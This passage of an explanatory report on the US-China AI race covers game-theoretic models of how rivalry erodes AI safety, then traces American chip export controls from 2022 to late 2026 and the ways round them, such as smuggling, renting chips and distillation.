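Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both set *s* = 2/2 = 1 and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, it sets *s* to half that capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, the average for the higher of two random draws between 0 and 2. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk is 1/3. If capabilities are public, the risk is 5/12, averaged over all possible gaps in capability. The table adds two variations, both with *µ* = 2.

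| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk by nearly half wherever there was any risk. Adding three teams makes the risk much worse, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams reduce the risk because they make a weak team less likely to win.

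Surprisingly, knowledge can raise the risk in this model, and complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the other two conditions. Which of those two is riskier depends on the model's parameters. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, for example, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when everything is public.

The teams in this model choose a safety level once and can never observe each other and respond. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that published test scores showing Chinese AI models close behind American ones are dangerous information, even though the result, taken literally, suggests this.

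### Close races and lopsided ones

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Each of two states has a performance *k*, its capability minus its safety, and the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops affecting the result and the model becomes the same as the older one.

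More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state gives up safety only if it expects the extra speed to help. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, because the laggard has little to gain from recklessness, but they cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

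Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America rushed to build missiles. By the time American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A false belief in a large Soviet lead had driven the build-up. Jamieson's $70 billion figure similarly made China's AI spending look far larger than it was. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and Washington rushed to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. The missile race also led to unnecessary weapons, which are a different danger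 from a technology that fails.

Enmity in this model depends on the size of the prize as well as on dislike, since a state loses more if its rival gets a world-changing weapon than if the rival gets a slightly better tank. A government that believes in the strong sense of "decisive", in which the first to reach superintelligence dominates the rest, will therefore behave like a bitter enemy even towards a country it does not hate.

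The paper also considers what happens if democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, an assumption based on research about military casualties. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. This result supports part of Johnson's argument, since caution does put a state at a greater disadvantage when its rival is careless. But it gives no reason to think the resulting race is good for the democracy.

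*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changes a different assumption by letting states wait. Two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait, in which case it may learn more. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of disaster. A version one level below its knowledge is safer but weaker. At the third level, the technology is completely safe.

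They then compare a tie, in which both states are at level two, with a gap, in which one is at level two and the other at level one. Three cases follow, depending on enmity multiplied by (roughly) the chance that the laggard's cruder technology would work:

- If the product is very low, nobody deploys until the technology is safe, and there is no risk.
- In a middle range, the laggard waits until it catches up, and only then do both states deploy. The tie is more dangerous.
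- If the product is high, the laggard gambles on what it has. The gap is more dangerous, and the risk falls if the laggard catches up.

Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck avoid cheating if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. A runner who is only somewhat behind may see cheating as the only way to win.

This contradicts the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a tie was the worst possible position. Teams in that model act only once, so a tied team gains nothing by waiting. In the newer model, a tied state can gain by waiting because it has a fair chance of reaching the safe version first. Which model fits AI better depends on whether developers who take more time learn how to make their systems safe.

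If America's lead is only several months and China thinks it is in this kind of race, China would be a laggard close enough to compete. Slowing China a little could then increase the danger, while putting it far behind could reduce it. Stafford and colleagues warn against using such results as a guide, and think that reducing enmity or dissuading both sides from deploying may work better. *The IAEA Solution*, a related paper, studies a bargain in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

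Better safety research can also make disaster more likely in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can wait too. An advance that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough that states would deploy it anyway. All these results assume the two states settle on the least risky equilibrium available, so they describe best cases.

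### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

People who think a slowdown is impossible often call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer neither racing to both racing. Two other games offer the same choices and differ only in how each side ranks the four possible outcomes, but they lead to very different advice. In a *stag hunt*, each side wants to hold back if the other does, but wants to race if the other races. In *chicken*, each side wants to race if the other holds back, but would rather hold back than have both race.

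| Game | Ranking, from best to worst | What must be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone | The prize for racing alone outweighs the danger, and joining a race beats losing it |
| Stag hunt | Both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone | Racing is too dangerous even for a sure winner, but joining a race still beats losing it |
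| Chicken | Race alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both race | The prize for racing alone outweighs the danger, but a two-sided race is so dangerous that losing is better |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out the boundary between the first two games. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, and a loss of control is doom for both. Let doom be *d* times as bad as winning is good, and let *p* be the chance of doom. Racing alone is worth (1 − *p*) − *pd*, which is less than nothing when

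*p* > 1/(1 + *d*)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of doom above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1%. The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. By this formula, 50% is the right boundary only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. A commenter objected that some people may value winning that highly, for instance because they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death.

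Chicken cannot arise in this version, because the chance of doom is the same whether one side races or both do. In the models above, rivalry makes the racers careless, which is a good reason to drop that assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of doom is 5% when one side races alone and 15% when both race, with the other assumptions unchanged. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *d* is below 9.5 and chicken if *d* is between 9.5 and 19. Above 19, each side does best by holding back, whatever the other does.

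It matters which game the rivalry resembles, because the best strategy differs in each. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back means little unless someone can enforce it. In a stag hunt, reassurance and inspection may be enough. In chicken, each side gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, so that the other gives way. Trump's statement that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" would make sense in chicken but would be a mistake in a stag hunt, because it would give China a reason to race.

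Researchers disagree about which game best describes the race, mostly because they assume different stakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value relative capability above absolute safety. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, which is essentially a stag hunt. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, gives a less definite answer than its title suggests. In its model, two countries choose simultaneously between a normal and an accelerated programme. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

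### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to put numbers on that boundary for superintelligence. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the argument from its equations. Each of two states either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. A state's expected payoff is

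(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* is its rival's. A safe win is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost to its chance of winning. The boost shrinks as technological uncertainty, *σ*, grows.

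There are two questions to ask about each state. Would it pause if its rival paused? And would it pause even if its rival raced? The answers produce four "worlds":

- *Preemption*: both states race, because the fear of being overtaken outweighs the fear of catastrophe.
- *Trust*: each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- *Safe harmony*: both states pause because racing is not worth the danger.
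- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7, with uncertainty back at 0.1, lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

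A large lead makes a pause easier for the leader but not for its rival. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause by itself once *C* is about 1. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7. Between those values, it could make sense for America, as leader, to pause and for China to race. America would then have about a 33% chance of losing, up from 10% if both paused.

 

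Dividing *W* by 1 + *C* converts the payoffs into enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, which is how bad a rival's safe victory would be relative to catastrophe. For the equally matched states, a mutual pause becomes stable once enmity falls below about 39%. A state would pause alone only if enmity were below about 10%. Self-interest can therefore favour a joint moratorium at much higher levels of enmity than a unilateral one.

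This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that racing carries a 15% risk, a figure Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, the lowest *C* at which a mutual pause is stable would rise from about 1.6 to 2.9. The second is that a "pause" removes all danger while still letting one state eventually win safely, which describes slow and careful development better than an indefinite ban.

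### Pacing, and who can see it

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published a model of pacing, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, within two weeks of Amodei's essay. Two companies choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*.

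The result depends on how the risk of disaster, averaged in a particular way over a race, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

Below the lower cutoff, the companies race and cannot sustain pacing. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, safer technology could tempt states to deploy it.

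The companies in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept the pacing they describe. The leader slows down or stops while the follower develops at full speed, and the two advance together only once the follower has caught up. Amodei wants democracies to slow down without losing their lead, but this equilibrium requires the leader to give up its lead.

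Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the time a model can stay hidden is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside companies could shorten it.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn. When rivals can see each other's progress and respond to it, each can punish the other for speeding up, and that threat keeps both slow. The newer assumption, that rivals can respond, seems more realistic for an agreement between America and China, which would last for years. Without an agreement, seeing each other's progress could still encourage them to race.

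### A rule for accepting a restriction

A government deciding on a safety rule can use a simpler calculation. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a restriction on American developers cuts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6%, counting catastrophes that Chinese systems cause. It also raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 35%. Let *b* be how bad a Chinese lead would be, apart from any catastrophe, as a fraction of how bad a catastrophe would be. The restriction is worth accepting if

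0.15 × *b* < 0.04, or *b* < 0.04/0.15, which is about 27%

Someone should accept the restriction if they think a Chinese lead would be a tenth as bad as catastrophe, but refuse it if they think the lead would be half as bad. This fraction, *b*, is the same ratio as enmity. It is 1 or more for anyone who sincerely believes "Better dead than Red", because they consider a Chinese lead at least as bad as catastrophe.

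The ratio between a restriction's two effects matters more than its size. A testing law that cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point and raised the chance of a Chinese lead by one point would be worthwhile for any *b* below 50%. Many people who should accept this modest law should reject the ambitious restriction.

China's response changes the answer much more. Suppose that if China adopted a matching restriction, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4% and the chance of a Chinese lead would rise only to 22%. The table shows the result for different probabilities that China adopts one.

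| Chance that China matches | Fall in risk of catastrophe | Rise in chance of a Chinese lead | Accept if *b* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 points | 15 points | 27% |
| 25% | 4.5 points | 11.75 points | 38% |
| 50% | 5 points | 8.5 points | 59% |
| 100% | 6 points | 2 points | 300% |

If China is certain to match, even someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be twice as bad as catastrophe should accept. A government that puts *b* at 50% should refuse to act alone, but should accept if it thinks there is at least a 41% chance that China will match. It could also write a rule that lapses unless China follows, which would limit the risk as long as it could check what China was doing.

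Real decisions don't come with such exact numbers, and people who disagree about a restriction may disagree about any of them. The rule still helps separate these disagreements. Johnson's remark that "we will lose our edge to China" is about the increased chance of a Chinese lead. It doesn't address how much safety the restriction would add, how bad losing the edge would be, or how China would respond.

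### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is one of them, but it acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. American companies compete with each other at least as directly as they compete with China. A national rule that binds all of them stops each from gaining by being less careful than the others, even if China does nothing. A model with a single American player leaves out this benefit and so understates how useful domestic rules are. However, more players make an international agreement harder to monitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model they usually make the race more dangerous.

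The models also leave out copying, since they treat each side's capability as fixed in advance or as something it builds up by itself. In practice, Chinese developers can learn from published research, distil American models and build on open-weight ones, and American developers can use Chinese open-weight models too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. If a follower's progress depends partly on the leader's, a leader that slows down also slows the follower, so it loses less of its lead than it would if the two developed independently. It also gains less by racing ahead. Copying may also spread danger, because a developer can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards.

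Of the things the models leave out, domestic politics is the hardest to add. The models assume that each country acts on a single set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that governments guide what their companies do. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country contains many smaller games, and that a party facing a presidential election every four years may favour short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A politician may also lose more by visibly falling behind China than by accepting a small risk of a disaster that might come after they leave office. For that politician, *b* could be well above 27%, even if most voters would put it lower.

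## From October 2022: limiting China's access to chips

For years, American officials were content to keep China's chip industry a couple of generations behind their own. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of his AI commission. The CHIPS and Science Act, the main American attempt to match China, had become law the month before. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department moved to constrain China as well, by limiting its access to chips.

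A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can keep raising the limit as its own chips improve. The new aim of the largest possible lead gives it a reason to keep the limit fixed, so that the gap widens every year. Sullivan's reasons were about national security, and the claim that a lead also gives more time for AI safety became prominent later.

### Why chips are the pressure point

Governments can withhold chips from a rival more easily than data, researchers or ideas. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the usual reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials can detect chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers, and very few companies make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI processors, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme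 ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms in South Korea and the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

Anthropic adds that researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, so a shortage slows progress in algorithms too. Anthropic is responding to people who expect scarcity to make Chinese engineers more inventive. More chips probably lead to more discoveries, but that doesn't settle how far good engineering can stretch a limited supply.

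### How the performance thresholds worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip met two criteria.

The first test measured processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, the same as the A100's speed. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a fast link seemed a good sign that a chip was suited to training.

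Restricting only chips that met both tests turned out to be a mistake. Nvidia slowed the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, left their processing power almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In early 2025, Dario Amodei told Jordan Schneider of the podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed quite early that developers could work around the slower link when training models.

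BIS revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of *performance density*, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that test, a company could have sold many small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to combine. A chip also needed a licence if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. BIS set a lower band of limits for weaker chips.

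Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the new limits. It scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density entered the lower band. Its density is about 2.9, and a chip with its score needed 3.2 to enter the band. Neither limit covered memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Faster memory matters a great deal for *inference*, the running of a finished model, and much less for training. Amodei recommended banning the H20 because newer "reasoning" models also use inference during training.

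The scores below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free sale until October 2023 |
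| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Free sale until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The 2023 revision also closed two gaps unrelated to chip performance. Exporters now needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. BIS also added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips to its list of restricted companies. Foundries anywhere that make chips for these companies need a licence before delivering them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

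### Chipmaking tools and the need for allies

The United States could control the chips largely by itself, because it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, and every leading chip factory uses some. Under this *foreign direct product rule*, TSMC needs American permission to ship certain chips to China, even though it makes them in Taiwan.

Chipmaking tools were harder to restrict. The October 2022 rule required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, memory chips at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. It also stopped American citizens and residents from supporting such factories without permission, and several toolmakers withdrew staff within days. But Chinese factories could still buy tools from ASML or from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon.

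Under American pressure, the Netherlands had refused to license EUV machines for China since 2019. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with Washington to restrict more equipment. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Dutch government began to require them for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. Neither country's rules named China.

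The coalition announced its intentions eight months before acting on them, which gave Chinese factories time to buy what they could before the rules took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled, from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

In December 2024 the United States used both persuasion and pressure to get its allies to restrict chip technology exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American authority to more chipmaking tools made abroad, and the rule package added high-bandwidth memory and about 140 entities to the controls. Countries with comparable rules of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt. In effect, allies could write the restrictions themselves or have the United States write them. Pax Silica, a later US chip-supply partnership, relies more on inviting countries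 to take part.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) surveys several more rules that the Biden administration issued in its last weeks. One of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), made foundries presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise. It followed the discovery that TSMC had made processors that reached Huawei's products through another customer.

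The most ambitious of these controls was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (15 January 2025). It divided the world into three groups: about 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, embargoed countries such as China remained barred, and all other countries faced quotas. It also put the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Bureau reasoned that chips reach China through third countries, so restricting sales to China alone would fail.

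The middle group included Poland and several other members of the EU and NATO, which were unhappy that Washington trusted them less than their neighbours. Chipmakers also objected. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents the American industry, accepted in its comments that export controls are an important security tool, but it had already complained that the government rushed this rule out without consulting companies. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. The update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records the announcement.

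Exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever they operated.

### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose processing score is more than six times the H20's.

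The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licence applications covering chips that score under 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they are exported, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

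The detour through an American laboratory also let the US government collect a 25% tariff on the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so it was convenient to tax the chips on entry. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), this arrangement infuriated those who wanted to deprive Chinese developers of compute altogether.

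Beijing then imposed much of the restriction itself. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that by July more Chinese buyers had American licences but deliveries remained negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company had American permission for perhaps 100,000 chips but had to leave most of them outside the mainland. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), around 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong by November, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

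That month Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China, though it had just sold $2.4 billion of them there in a single quarter. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

### The tightening before the Shenzhen summit

Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips. BIS had advised in 2009 that selling remote use of a computer is not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that could not have bought them.

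On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to limit this. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes a dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a few days earlier amid a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspected of diverting chips to China.

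The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit, but does not seem to have spoiled the mood. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and an hour of friendly talks that left the disagreement over chips unresolved.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The January 2026 rule on the H200 and the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), set most of the current policy on chips.

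| Transaction | Position |
|---|---|
| Chips above the H200 class, to China | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| H200-class and weaker controlled chips, from the US to China | Licence needed, case-by-case review with the January conditions |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
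| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, counted across linked data centres. About 760 H200s reach that score. The limit is strict by frontier standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, each with the same score as an H200, so the threshold would cover a training run using little more than a third as many chips. Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

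The requirement has one large exception, for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance needs enormous numbers of processors for these systems, and the same processors can train a language model. How well the exception works will therefore depend heavily on whether data centres can tell, and will report, what their customers are running.

The November rule also repealed the diffusion rule, along with the export classification for model weights, but Morrison Foerster notes that American authority over foreign-made AI chips still applies worldwide. BIS issued the November rule as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, so details could still change.

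In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by restricted companies. China responded with new limits on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers depend on, and Washington backed down within weeks. It suspended the measure until 9 November 2026 as the two sides made a trade truce (Federal Register, 2025). Trump and Xi have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

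Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders in both chambers agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The government already presumes it will refuse such sales, but an administration can change its own rules in a day, as it did with the H20. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections when the proposal appeared in July. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, including three chip measures, on 8 December, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

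### Ways round the controls

Smuggling is the most obvious way around the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the scale of smuggling. Megaspeed may be the largest known case. It reportedly bought $12 billion of AI chips through deals with Nvidia, and some may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Officials consider diversion unusually likely in the five countries in the November rule.

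Amodei thinks the controls can work even if some chips get through. He told Schneider that nobody should expect them to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. A million chips would cost nearly $100 billion, and a purchase of that size is much harder to hide.

He was also less worried about renting chips, because an American supplier can cut off a customer immediately, whereas a company that owns chips can keep training new models. But a customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained.

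The chip rules do almost nothing to prevent distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Companies can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but intruders can adapt, as they do to other security measures. If distillation works well, a lead in compute produces a smaller lead in models than the number of chips suggests.

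### DeepSeek R1 as a test

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best one OpenAI had released by then. DeepSeek had reported that the computing for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost under $6 million. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

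They had a point, because the controls were meant to stop a Chinese company from doing this. But R1 mainly tested the 2022 thresholds, since DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia sold legally until October 2023. Amodei, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of several kinds, including perhaps 10,000 H100s that it must have obtained by evading the rules. DeepSeek did not confirm the estimate, but if it is roughly right, R1 came from a company with a large supply of good American chips.

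The low cost is also less surprising than it looked. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model that matched one from the previous year for a quarter of the price would have been on trend. He thought DeepSeek's model was on trend, but that it was new for a Chinese company to be the one to achieve the expected reduction. Amodei had a commercial reason to play down a competitor, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said much the same about the controls in 2024. He told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips.

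R1 shows that a talented team can get within months of the frontier using tens of thousands of chips, but not that the team could stay that close once American companies were using many times more.

### Huawei's share of the compute

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projected that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations published the same figures in a December 2025 report, in which he argued for keeping the controls.

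Huawei's share is forecast to fall from 4% to 2% because it is growing much more slowly than Nvidia. If Nvidia's output tripled over the year, Huawei's could grow by half and its share would still drop to 2%. The forecast also rests on product plans, which either company may miss.

The 4% figure compares Huawei with Nvidia, not China with the United States. Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, and the figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also leaves out Huawei's domestic competitors and every American chip that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. Anthropic mentions a broader estimate that if America tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. That gap is still very large, but it is less than half the 25-fold gap that 4% seems to imply.

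### The gap in months

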